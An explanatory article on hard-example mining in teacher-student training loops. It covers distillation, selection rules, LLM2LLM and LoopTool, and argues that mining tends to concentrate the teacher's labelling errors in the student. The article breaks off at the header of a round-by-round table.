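# Hard-example mining in teacher–student training loops, and how students drift toward the teacher's errors

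## What is a teacher–student loop that mines hard examples?

A teacher–student loop is a training procedure in which one model, the teacher, supplies training data for another, the student, over several rounds. The teacher may label existing inputs, attach probabilities to them or write new ones. The teacher is usually larger and more expensive to run than the student, which is the model intended for deployment. Engineers build these loops because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can label inputs in bulk.

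A loop that mines hard examples chooses new training cases by difficulty rather than at random. A selection rule ranks a pool of data by difficulty, the teacher labels the top-ranked cases, and those cases go into the student's training set. Difficulty depends on who finds the case hard and how that is measured. A case can be hard for the student because the student's predicted probability is near one half, hard for the teacher because repeated queries return different answers, or hard for people because annotators disagree about it. These kinds of difficulty often overlap, but they need not.

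Training on a model's labels and mining for hard cases have separate histories, and the trouble with these loops comes from joining the two.

### Learning from another model's labels

The standard way to train one model on another's output is distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton and his co-authors wanted to compress models that predict well but need too much computation to serve to many users, so they trained a small network to reproduce the predictions of a large network, or the average predictions of many networks.

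An ordinary classifier learns from hard labels, which give one class a probability of one and every other class zero. A trained network outputs a probability for every class, and those probabilities can themselves serve as training targets, known as soft labels or soft targets. The probabilities for the wrong classes provide information that hard labels lack. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network will very rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The ratio of those two probabilities carries information about which things resemble each other.

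For a confident network these small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Temperature is the remedy. The network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives a message the logits 6, 3 and 0 for "harmless", "insult" and "threat". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At $T=3$ they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the ranking stays the same but the two less likely classes get much more probability. The teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student goes back to $T=1$ afterwards.

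Where true labels exist, the student can learn from both sources through a weighted loss:

$$L = \alpha\, T^2\, H(p^{\text{teacher}}_T,\, p^{\text{student}}_T) + (1-\alpha)\, H(y,\, p^{\text{student}}_1)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, the subscripts give the temperature, and $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target $p$ is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the soft-label term, which shrink as $1/T^2$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true label. According to *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022), Hinton and colleagues found that $\alpha$ works best close to 1. This slightly overstates the original paper, which recommends a considerably lower weight on the true labels in general and used a relative weight of 0.5 for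 them in its speech-recognition experiment.

The effect of $\alpha$ on a teacher's mistake is easiest to see at $T=1$. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that the two-part loss is then equivalent to training on a single blended target, $(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\,p^{\text{teacher}}$. If the teacher gives a harmless message a 0.9 probability of being a threat and $\alpha = 0.9$, the blended target is 0.81 for "threat" and 0.19 for "harmless", so the student learns the wrong answer even though the right one is in the training file. The target favors the true label only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.56. A case that no person has labelled has no $y$ to blend in, so $\alpha$ is in effect 1.

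For each class, the gradient of the soft-label term with respect to the student's logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$ (before the $T^2$ factor), where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $p_i$ is the teacher's. The correct label does not appear in this expression, so the gradient falls to zero when the student matches the teacher, even if the teacher is wrong.

Distillation works very well with a good teacher. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained on hard labels without regularization made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised its bias towards that class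 by an amount tuned on the test set. So a student can learn the teacher's behaviour on a whole class of inputs it never saw in training, which is useful when the teacher handles that class correctly.

The student rarely copies the teacher exactly, though. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two models' probabilities case by case in more than 20 image and language settings and found that students tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence. Most often, the student is even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence is low, but in other settings it is even more confident where the teacher's confidence is high.

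A simpler practice is to keep only the teacher's top answer and discard the probabilities. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained on the model's most probable class for each unlabelled input as if it were the true label. With 600 labelled MNIST digits and the rest of the training pool unlabelled, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee's model was its own teacher. This is called self-training, and *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces it to a 1965 paper by Scudder. The usual method, according to *Self-Training* (2022), is to train on the labelled data, pseudo-label the unlabelled cases where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, add them to the training set and train again. Classical self-training therefore keeps the cases where the pseudo-label is most likely to be right, whereas hard-example mining looks for the doubtful ones.

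### Where mining came from

Hard-example mining began as a way of coping with too many easy examples. In 1994, Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio at MIT were training a program to find faces in photographs. Faces were straightforward to collect, but useful non-faces were harder to find because almost every patch of almost every picture is a non-face, and most do little to improve the detector. Sung and Poggio used a method they called bootstrapping. They started with a small set of non-faces, trained the detector, ran it on a series of images, added the patches it wrongly marked as faces to the training set as non-faces, and trained it again.

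Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same method on pictures of scenery that contained no faces. They started from 1,000 patches of random pixels and added at most 250 false alarms per pass. A typical run selected about 8,000 non-faces out of 146,212,178 available patches. A hard example was a patch that the current detector mistook for a face, and they could be certain it was a mistake because the pictures contained no faces.

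The method was later called hard negative mining, as *Representation Learning from Limited Educational Data with Crowdsourced Labels* (2020) notes, and it became routine in object detection. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) applied it to a neural detector and used annotations to determine which detections were mistakes. A detection counted as a hard negative when its overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with every annotated face was below 0.5.

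Boosting, a general method for making a learning algorithm more accurate, achieves a similar result by reweighting examples. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) explains its best-known form, AdaBoost. The algorithm trains a sequence of simple classifiers on the same labelled data, raising the weight of the examples each one misclassifies before training the next. If a classifier's weighted error rate is $\epsilon$, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$, divides the weight of each correctly classified example by the same factor, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the factor is 2, and the misclassified examples go from a fifth of the total weight to half, so they count for more in training the next classifier. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

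All of these methods rely on labels that come from outside the model in training. Someone drew the boxes, picked pictures without faces, or labelled the dataset before boosting began. Those labels could be wrong, and AdaBoost will keep adding weight to a mislabelled example as long as its classifiers predict the example's true class. But the labels did not depend on any model's predictions.

In a teacher–student loop, the teacher labels the mined cases, and in most loops nobody checks more than a few of those labels. When the student's answer differs from the label, the engineers know only that two models disagree. The mining step still steers training towards the student's apparent mistakes, but an answer counts as a mistake whenever it differs from the teacher's label.

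### One round, step by step

In an invented example, a messaging service wants a small, fast classifier that flags threats. Its moderators have labelled 2,000 messages, and the loop starts from these trusted examples, called the seed data. A large language model, prompted with the service's written policy, acts as the teacher. The engineers train a first student on the seed data, and then each round runs as follows.

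1. The current student scores a pool of a million unlabelled messages, giving each a probability of being a threat.
2. A selection rule ranks the pool and keeps the 5,000 hardest messages. Here "hardest" means that the student's probability is closest to one half; other rules use the teacher's uncertainty or the disagreement between the two models.
3. The teacher labels the 5,000 messages, with hard or soft labels. In some loops it also writes new messages that resemble them.
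4. The engineers add the newly labelled messages to the training set, often with extra weight.
5. They retrain the student on the enlarged set.
6. They test the new student on messages held back from training, and return to step 1. Human labels being scarce, the labels on this test set may well come from the teacher too.

Suppose the first student gives the message "spoil the finale and I will end you" a 0.52 probability of being a threat. The selection rule picks it because 0.52 is close to one half. The teacher labels it a threat with 97% confidence, though a moderator would have called it banter. The student trains on that label, along with the same label on a few dozen similar jokes, and afterwards gives such messages a probability of about 0.9. On a teacher-labelled test set, its answers on all these jokes now count as correct. The selection rule is also unlikely to select the message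 or similar ones again, because 0.9 is far from one half.

### Blind spots, inherited errors and drift

The teacher in this example has a blind spot, a kind of input on which it is systematically wrong and usually confident. If it instead mislabelled one joke in fifty for no discernible reason, the other forty-nine labels would mostly outweigh the error. But a teacher that mislabels nearly all jokes of this form gives the student a consistent rule, which the student then learns. Some evidence from older detectors suggests that errors cluster in this way. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) gathered thousands of a face detector's false alarms from unlabelled video, and a large percentage of them came from a few types of object.

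Soft labels can show the student where the teacher is uncertain, as when the teacher splits its probability 55 to 45. In a blind spot, the teacher has little uncertainty for the labels to show. The retail banking paper observes that when a teacher is very confident, its soft labels start to look like hard ones.

An inherited error is a case on which the student gives the same wrong answer as the teacher. When there are more than two classes, both models can be wrong in different ways. If the true answer is "harmless", the teacher's answer is "threat" and the student's is "insult", the student has made an error of its own. With only two classes, any case that both models get wrong is an inherited error. The definition doesn't require the teacher to have caused the error, since the student might have made the same mistake without ever seeing the teacher's label.

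Drift is a rise, over rounds, in the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeats. Let $E$ be the set of cases in a fixed test sample on which the teacher is wrong, and let $s_t(x)$ and $g(x)$ be the answers of the round-$t$ student and of the teacher. The share is

$$I_t = \frac{\left|\{x \in E : s_t(x) = g(x)\}\right|}{|E|}$$

and the loop drifts if $I_t$ goes up as $t$ does. (Elsewhere in machine learning "drift" often means that the incoming data change over time, which is a different matter.) Drift is compatible with rising accuracy, because a student can improve on the many cases that the teacher gets right while it takes over more of the teacher's mistakes on the rest. Nor can anyone compute $I_t$ from the teacher's labels, since by those labels $E$ is empty. It takes answers from some other source, which in practice means people.

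### Three kinds of hard case

Mining can help or harm depending on which examples the selection rule picks, and an example can rank as hard for the student for different reasons.

Some examples are hard for the student only because it has trained on too few like them. The right answer is clear to a competent person, as with a threat phrased in recent slang. If the teacher can interpret the slang, its label is correct and the student improves a lot from a few examples. People who recommend mining have these cases in mind.

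Other cases are ambiguous because competent people who read the message carefully would still disagree. "You'll regret this" may be a threat or a prediction, and a reader can't tell which without the rest of the conversation. The teacher still has to label it. If people are evenly split, a hard label records one answer as certain. A soft label preserves the split only if the teacher's probabilities reflect it. Over thousands of such messages, the student learns to resolve them as the teacher does, which might not be how the moderators would.

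Other cases are wrongly labelled, meaning they have a clear right answer but a different label in the training set. Seed data can contain a few because of human error, but in a loop most arise at step 3, like the message about the finale, which had no label until the teacher gave it a wrong one. If the rest of the training data contradict that label, the student will keep failing to fit it, and a rule that looks for badly fitted training cases will select it round after round.

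*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, 2020) gives some reason to take the mislabelled group seriously even where people supplied the labels. The method sorts examples by how a model behaves on them during training. The examples that the model found hard to learn were often mislabelled, while "ambiguous" examples contributed most to performance on data unlike the training set. An example is "ambiguous" if the model's probability for the recorded label fluctuates during training, though a person might find many such examples clear. A selection rule that uses only the student's probability has even less information, so it can't distinguish between the slang threat, "you'll regret this" and the joke about the finale when the student scores all three at 0.52.

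## How are hard cases chosen and fed back, and does it help the student?

The messaging service's selection rule is easy to run because it needs only the student's probabilities, and engineers can use it before anyone has labelled the pool. Other rules use more information, such as a label, the teacher's probabilities or both models' answers. A rule's effect on drift depends mostly on whether it can select cases from the teacher's blind spots, where the teacher is confident but wrong.

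Five rules for choosing hard cases cover most loops. In the table, $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for class $i$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the teacher's two highest probabilities. The student's answer is $s(x)$, the teacher's answer is $g(x)$, $y$ is a trusted label, and $\ell$ is whatever label the training file contains.

| Selection rule | A case counts as hard when | Can it select a confident teacher error? |
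|---|---|---|
| High student loss | $-\log q_{\ell}(x)$ is large | Yes |
| Student error against a trusted label | $s(x) \neq y$ | Yes, but the case keeps its trusted label |
| Teacher uncertainty | the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is large, or the margin $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ is small | No |
| Teacher–student disagreement | $s(x) \neq g(x)$ | Yes, until the student copies the error |
| Middle band of answer agreement | $a_{\text{low}} \le a(x) \le a_{\text{high}}$, where $a(x)$ is the share of one model's repeated answers that match its commonest answer | Yes if the student gives the answers, no if the teacher does |

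### Rules that compare the student with a label

High student loss is the direct successor of hard negative mining. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, built the search for hard cases into the training step. Their detector computes its loss on the candidate regions of a picture and then learns only from the regions with the highest losses. This improved accuracy on PASCAL VOC, a standard object-detection benchmark, and the method became more effective as datasets grew larger and harder. (Their top scores, 78.9% and 76.3% mean average precision on the 2007 and 2012 editions, also include other improvements to the detector, so they don't measure mining alone.)

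In a teacher–student loop, $\ell$ is the teacher's answer rather than a person's, and the loss is highest where the student is most confident of a different answer. For example, the teacher labelled the joke about the finale a threat. A student that gives "threat" a probability of 0.52 has a loss of 0.65, while a student that correctly gives it only 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The rule therefore ranks the joke higher when the student has it right. It also takes a lot of teacher compute, because the teacher must label the whole pool before anyone can compute a loss.

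Comparing the student's answer with a trusted label avoids both problems, but it works only on cases that already have one, usually the seed data. A selected case may well be of a kind the teacher gets wrong. That does no harm by itself, because the case keeps its trusted label. The teacher's errors can enter the training data only if the teacher then writes new cases modelled on it.

The rule depends on the labels being reliable. In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to find Java comments that no longer match the code. They inspected 600 cases that a widely used dataset marked as mismatches and found that 274 (45.67%) were not. They therefore cleaned the dataset with fixed rules and a vote among three language models before mining it, so the labels they mined against also came partly from models.

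In each round, Zhong and colleagues take a random 10% of the cases the classifier gets wrong and have a language model write similar ones. They sample to keep the most frequent kinds of error from dominating. But a random sample only reduces the number of new cases. On average, it doesn't change the proportion of each kind of error or of mislabelled cases.

A student can also memorize its seed examples and stop failing on them without having learned the task. Song, Razdan and colleagues (*Learning from Generalization Patterns*, 2025) therefore mine errors on a separate validation set as well as on the training set. They group the validation errors into patterns, and a larger model writes new training examples to address each pattern. The validation questions never enter the training data.

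### Rules that use the teacher's confidence

Selecting examples by teacher uncertainty misses the errors the teacher makes confidently. If the teacher mislabels the finale joke with 97% confidence, its entropy is 0.13 and its margin is 0.94. If it splits 60 to 40 on "you'll regret this", its entropy is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, and its margin is 0.20. The rule therefore selects the second message and skips the joke.

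Mining the cases the teacher is uncertain about leaves out its blind spots, where it is wrong but confident. The student therefore won't learn those errors from the mined cases. But if engineers send the uncertain cases to people for checking, those people won't see the errors either.

A rule can get around this by combining the teacher's uncertainty with human labels. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, did so for a classifier that identifies the misconception behind a school pupil's explanation of a maths answer. The teacher is a 72-billion-parameter model and the smallest of their students has 4 billion. The main dataset has 36,695 labelled explanations, and the teacher scores each one after training on other parts of the data. Liu and colleagues then select two groups:

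- "Near-miss" cases are those where the teacher is right by a margin of at most 0.05, or where it ranks the recorded label second or third.
- "Hard-hard" cases are those where the teacher ranks the recorded label fourth or lower.

This rule can find blind spots because it uses the rank of the recorded label. In one of their examples, the recorded label marks the pupil's reasoning as correct. The teacher gives that label a probability of 0.044 and gives 0.937 to a category for vague or irrelevant explanations. The margin of 0.893 is far above 0.05, so a rule based on uncertainty alone would skip the case.

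What the student learns from a teacher error also depends on how the loss weights the recorded label and the teacher's output. Liu and colleagues split the near-miss and hard-hard groups at the median of a second difficulty score, $d\,e^{-H}$. Here $d$ is the gap between the student's highest probability and its probability for the recorded label, and $H$ is the entropy of the student's probabilities, so an example scores high when the student is confidently wrong. The loss has three terms: one for the recorded label, one for the teacher's probabilities, and one that rewards outputs pointing in the same direction as the teacher's. Low-scoring near-miss cases use only the recorded label, while low-scoring hard-hard cases use only the teacher's output. High-scoring cases in both groups weight all three terms equally.

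The weight is zero because the recorded labels are noisy, and a label that the teacher ranks very low may be a mistake. But when the label is right, the student trains on a confident teacher error with nothing to counter it. The paper also claims that its weighting relies more on the recorded label where the teacher is confidently wrong. Its weights don't support this for the two high-scoring subsets, which get the same 1:1:1 balance as the ordinary distillation stage before them.

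The second stage used 10.30% of the data and raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 90.24% to 91.98%, compared with 90.14% for the fine-tuned teacher. It is unclear how much of this gain came from selection. Liu and colleagues report 90.85% for a version without sample selection, and the same figure for a version trained on the selected cases with only the recorded labels.

*Multiple Instance Learning Framework with Masked Hard Instance Mining* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher's confidence to hide easy material. The task is to diagnose cancer from microscope slides, where each slide has a diagnosis but its thousands of small patches have no labels. A classifier trained on whole slides tends to rely on a few striking patches. To prevent this, a teacher scores every patch, and the training procedure masks some of the highest-scoring ones, typically under 5%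 of the total, then masks 70–90% of the remainder at random. The student has to reach the diagnosis from less obvious tissue, although a small extra network recovers some information from the randomly masked patches.

The teacher's parameters here are a running average of the student's. After each step they become $\theta_T \leftarrow \lambda\theta_T + (1-\lambda)\theta_S$, where $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the teacher's and student's parameters and $\lambda$ controls how slowly the teacher changes. As the student improves, new patches become easy for the teacher, and the masking shifts to them.

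Tang and colleagues warn that, early in training, the masking could hide every patch that shows a tumour, a problem they call "error instance mining". The student would then see only healthy tissue under the label "tumour", even though the original slide was labelled correctly. To reduce the risk, they take twice as many top-scoring patches as they need, mask a random half, and mask fewer as training goes on.

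On 899 lymph-node slides, the current version of the method raised the accuracy of three existing classifiers by 1.7 to 2.0 points. Results varied by about as much between data splits, although all three classifiers improved. The teacher never supplies the diagnosis, so its confident mistakes about individual patches can't become labels.

### Rules that compare answers

Selecting hard cases by teacher–student disagreement requires no human labels. If a question has one right answer, at least one of the models is wrong whenever they disagree, but the disagreement doesn't show which. This rule can select a case where the teacher is confidently wrong, but only until the student copies the error, because the two models then agree.

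*Lion* (2023) applies a graded version of this rule to open-ended instructions, with ChatGPT as the teacher. ChatGPT scores its own answer and the student's, and an instruction counts as hard when the gap between the scores reaches a threshold. Performance improved as the threshold rose from 0 to 1, then slipped between 1 and 2 because the hard instructions became less diverse. Because ChatGPT assigns the scores, it will probably rate its own confident mistakes highly, and it may give a lower score to a student that avoids them. ChatGPT also writes the new instructions for the next round, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that their quality depends heavily on this one fixed model.

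Engineers can choose hard cases by sampling several answers to each question from one model and keeping the questions with a moderate level of agreement, $a(x)$. If seven of ten answers match, $a(x)$ is 0.7. They drop questions where nearly all the answers match, because these are too easy, and questions where hardly any match, because these may be too hard or badly posed. R-Zero, in which one model writes questions for another to solve, selects questions this way. The selected questions can include the teacher's blind spots if the answers come from the student, but not if they come from the teacher, because the teacher gives nearly the same wrong answer every time and the agreement is too high.

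### Three ways of feeding cases back

After selection, the loop can reweight the hard cases, relabel them or have the teacher write similar ones.

Reweighting multiplies a case's loss by a factor $w$, and including the case $w$ times in the training set has much the same effect. Online hard example mining is an extreme version, with a weight of 1 for the hardest regions and 0 for the others. The labels don't change, so if a label is wrong, reweighting makes the wrong label count for more.

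Relabelling replaces a doubtful label with one from another source, which helps when the new source is right more often than the old one on these cases. A teacher that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate on the hard cases.

When the teacher generates cases similar to a hard one, it usually supplies both the new inputs and their answers. This is useful if the student has trained on too few examples of that kind. But if the teacher gets the original wrong, all the variants can contain the same error, and their labels will be consistent with each other.

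### LLM2LLM

*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) is an early loop of the third kind, and the best documented. It used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and Llama-2-7B as the student, both long superseded. It selects the cases where the student's answer is wrong according to a trusted label, and each round works as follows.

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original student on the current training set.
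2. Test it on the seed examples and collect the ones it gets wrong.
3. Show the teacher each failed seed with its correct answer, and ask for one new example that tests the same concept with different content.
4. Discard badly formatted outputs and near-duplicates, and add the rest to the training set.

The method repeats this for ten rounds. Lee and colleagues distinguish it from distillation because the teacher doesn't have to be accurate on the target task. The teacher sees the correct answer to the seed and only has to write a similar example, though it still has to get that new example right.

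The student gained most when it had the fewest seeds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy with 74 seeds rose from 0.99% to 19.56% after the teacher added 391 examples. With all 7,473 training problems as seeds, it rose from 36.01% to 41.24%. On movie-review sentiment, accuracy with 20 seeds rose from 52.87% to 92.66%.

Lee and colleagues also ran comparisons on GSM8K with 100 seeds:

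| Training data besides the 100 seeds | Examples added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.59% |
| Copies of the seeds with random word changes | 500 | 15.16% |
| Teacher-written variants of every seed | 500 | 18.12% |
| Further real training problems | 471 | 19.86% |
| Variants of failed seeds, one large round | 490 | 16.30% |
| Variants of failed seeds, ten small rounds (LLM2LLM) | 471 | 23.73% |
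| Ten rounds, also writing variants of the teacher's own examples | 4,302 | 18.32% |
| Ten rounds, continuing from the previous round's student | 230 | 14.71% |

Ten small rounds beat one large round by 7.4 points with slightly fewer examples. In the large round, the teacher wrote five variants per failed seed, so 490 additions imply that the student had failed on about 98 of the 100 seeds. Selecting only failed seeds therefore excluded almost none, and the result was no better than writing variants of every seed. Over the ten small rounds, the teacher wrote one variant per failed seed, so 471 additions imply about 47 failures per round. The advantage seems to come from testing the student again after each small addition, which lets the teacher concentrate on what the student still gets wrong.

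Part of that advantage may come from how the checkpoints were selected. GSM8K has no development set, so Lee and colleagues reported the best checkpoint's result on the test set, and ten rounds offer more checkpoints to choose from than one. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error at this accuracy is about 1.3 points, so taking the best of ten equally good students would add roughly 2 points by luck. Differences between training runs could add more, and the comparison has no error bars. Still, a gap of 7.4 points is hard to explain by luck. Ten rounds also beat one on CaseHOLD, a set of legal multiple-choice questions, 64.50% to 59.94%.

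Accuracy was 23.75% when the teacher worked from seeds only and 18.32% when it also wrote variants of its own earlier examples, which is the comparison most relevant to drift. (Lee and colleagues report both 23.75% and the table's 23.73% for the seeds-only setting.) In early experiments they found logical errors in some of the teacher's examples, and they argue that writing variants of these could spread the errors. Zhong and colleagues adopted the seeds-only rule for the same reason.

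The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. The loop that reused the teacher's examples added 4,302 of them, about nine times as many as the other loop, so the seeds made up about 2% of its training set instead of about 18%. Lee and colleagues suggest a second cause, that the data had moved away from the original distribution. Correct examples could also cause that shift if they grew less and less like real GSM8K problems. Nobody counted the wrong answers in either set. A cleaner test would add the same number of examples in both conditions and have people check a sample of each. On CaseHOLD, where the numbers added were closer (351 and 198), the difference was only 0.75 points.

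Continuing to train the previous round's student instead of starting afresh gave 14.71%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student overfit to the seeds. The loop added only 230 examples to the seeds over ten rounds, which fits this explanation, because a student that has memorized its seeds fails on fewer of them and leaves the teacher less to work from.

The choice of teacher also mattered. With 74 seeds, the student reached 11.83% with Llama-2-70B as the teacher, 19.56% with GPT-3.5 and 19.79% with GPT-4-Turbo. Llama-2-70B wrote less varied examples than the GPT models, so the gap may not be due to accuracy alone.

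### LoopTool and its checks on labels

*LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that checks labels as it mines hard examples of tool calling, in which a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. Qwen3-32B generates and judges the data, and Qwen3-8B is the student. The loop starts from 28,000 synthetic tool calls that passed both rule-based checks and a review by Qwen3-32B, so it has no human-labelled seed data. The student trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its call matches the label and 0 otherwise, so a wrong label rewards a wrong call.

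After each round, the student answers every training case again. If the answer matches the label, the loop treats the case as mastered. If not, Qwen3-32B compares the two and returns one of four verdicts:

- If the student is wrong, the case stays in the training set.
- If the label is wrong, the student's answer replaces it.
- If both are correct, the case stays only if the student was unsure of its answer.
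- If both are wrong, the loop discards the case.

The loop measures the student's uncertainty by perplexity, $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log q(o_i)\right)$, where $q(o_i)$ is the student's probability for the $i$-th of the $L$ tokens in its output. The loop also keeps some high-perplexity cases that the student got right. Qwen3-32B then writes four variants of each case that received either of the first two verdicts, and the variants go through the same checks as the original data.

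The student improved more with the label check. On BFCL-v3, a public benchmark of function calling, it scored 71.20% after the first round and 73.00% after the second. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the check and treated every mismatch as a student error, the second-round score was 71.30%, so a full round of mining and expansion gained 0.1 points instead of 1.8. In the third round, the scores were 74.34% with the check and 72.61% without it. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but the student scored higher with the check in both rounds. This suggests that wrong labels among the mined cases can cancel most of the benefit of mining.

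Zhang and colleagues also compared feeding back newly written variants of hard cases with repeating the originals. Leaving out the variants lowered the second-round score from 73.00% to 71.50%. Repeating the original hard cases to replace them raised it to 72.38%, recovering more than half of the loss. In the third round, repetition recovered only about a quarter. New variants therefore helped more than repetition, at least when their labels were checked.

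The final student scored 74.93%, against 69.25% for Qwen3-32B. However, the check can still miss wrong labels in two ways. Qwen3-32B both writes the cases and judges them, so if it misreads a type of tool specification when writing, it may well misread it again when judging. Song and colleagues reduced this risk by having Claude 3.5 Haiku check what Llama 3.3 70B had written. The judge also reviews only mismatches, so when the student has learned to reproduce a wrong label, its answer matches and the loop counts the case as mastered.

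### Hard examples when data are scarce

LLM2LLM's success with a few dozen seeds is surprising because, according to the theory in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), keeping only the hard examples when pruning a small dataset does harm. It is better to keep the easy examples unless the initial dataset is large, in which case it is better to keep the hard ones.

The theory concerns perceptrons, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, defines the correct labels, and another learns from them. The closer an example is to the teacher's boundary, the harder it is. Its distance from the boundary is $m(x) = |w \cdot x| / \lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the teacher's weight vector. Roughly speaking, distant examples help a learner find the boundary's direction, and close ones help it place the boundary exactly. A learner with very little data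 needs the rough direction first.

*Lion* offers some practical support for including easy cases. In its experiments, an even split of new hard and easy instructions worked better than the other ratios tested, including hard instructions alone. Song and colleagues got less consistent results when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter student on 300, 600 or 1,000 examples, with the amount of synthetic data matched across methods. A method that writes new examples from the student's training errors raised GSM8K accuracy from 23.4% to 27.8% at 300 examples, but lowered it from 28.3% to 27.5% at 1,000. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the gain grew from 3.4 points at 300 examples to 23.2 at 1,000. With about 500 test questions, differences of two or three points could be chance, but the 23.2-point gain is too large for that. So the amount of data alone doesn't determine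 when targeting hard cases helps.

Three differences between LLM2LLM and the pruning theory probably explain why LLM2LLM gains with so little data. It keeps every seed example in the training set, including the easy ones, and the teacher only adds to them. At the start, almost every GSM8K seed also counts as hard, including those that a better student would find easy. And Llama-2-7B had already trained on a huge amount of text, so with 74 maths problems it was short only of examples of the task, whereas the theory's perceptron has no other data to learn from.

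Much of the gain may come from extra parameter updates rather than from hard cases. Lee and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 128. With 74 or 100 seeds, the whole training set fits in one batch, so the baseline student gets only about three updates. Adding 500 examples raises that to about 15. On GSM8K, copies of the seeds with random word changes contained no new mathematics, yet they raised accuracy from 1.59% to 15.16%, about three-fifths of LLM2LLM's total gain. Writing variants of every seed added another 3 points, and choosing failed seeds over ten rounds added 5.6 more, which is the fairest estimate of what mining contributed. On CaseHOLD, the corresponding figure was 1.1 points.

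The pruning theory also leaves out teacher error, the most important problem in a teacher–student loop. Its teacher defines the right answer, so an example close to the boundary is hard but never mislabelled. A language model that labels threats can be wrong, and the advice to keep hard examples when data are plentiful assumes that their labels are as reliable as those of easy ones.

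## Why does mining concentrate the teacher's mistakes?

In a teacher–student loop, hard cases usually have worse labels than easy ones. This happens whenever the selection rule is more likely to pick a wrongly labelled case than a correctly labelled one, even if the teacher is good.

Let $W$ mean that the teacher's label on a case is wrong, $\bar W$ that it is right, and $S$ that the rule selects the case. The teacher's overall error rate is $e = P(W)$. Bayes' rule gives the share of wrong labels among the selected cases:

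$$P(W \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid W)\,e}{P(S \mid W)\,e + P(S \mid \bar W)\,(1-e)}$$

The same result is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{P(W \mid S)}{P(\bar W \mid S)} = \lambda \cdot \frac{e}{1-e}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P(S \mid W)}{P(S \mid \bar W)}$$

A randomly chosen label has odds of $e/(1-e)$ of being wrong, and selection multiplies those odds by $\lambda$. If $\lambda > 1$, mined labels are wrong more often than randomly chosen ones, however small $e$ is. Classical self-training tries to push $\lambda$ below 1 by keeping the most confident pseudo-labels. Hard-example mining tends to push it above 1, because whatever makes a case hard for the student or uncertain for the teacher often makes the teacher's label less reliable.

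When the student and teacher disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. So in mining by disagreement, $P(S \mid W)$ is the share of the teacher's errors that the student avoids, and $P(S \mid \bar W)$ is the student's error rate on the cases the teacher gets right. Any reasonable student that hasn't already copied most of the teacher's errors will have $\lambda > 1$. As the student gets better at the cases the teacher gets right, $P(S \mid \bar W)$ shrinks and $\lambda$ grows, unless the student is copying the teacher's errors just as fast.

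### An invented loop, round by round

Suppose a pool holds 100,000 yes/no cases and the teacher is wrong on 5,000 of them. The first student repeats 2,500 of those errors and is wrong on 7,600 other cases. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment.)

The two models disagree on 10,100 cases: 2,500 where only the teacher is wrong and 7,600 where only the student is. Mining by disagreement selects all of them, and 24.8% of them have wrong labels, against 5% in a random sample. Here $P(S \mid W)$ is 0.5 and $P(S \mid \bar W)$ is 0.08, so $\lambda$ is 6.25.

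Suppose that in each round the student learns 80% of the correct labels it still disagrees with and 40% of the wrong ones. After $t$ rounds, it still disagrees with $7{,}600 \times 0.2^t$ correct labels and $2{,}500 \times 0.6^t$ wrong ones. Round 0 in the table is the first student, and each row shows the cases that the loop would mine next.

| Round | Cases mined | Agreement with the teacher | True student error | Wrong labels among mined cases | Teacher errors repeated |
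|---|---|---|---|---|---|
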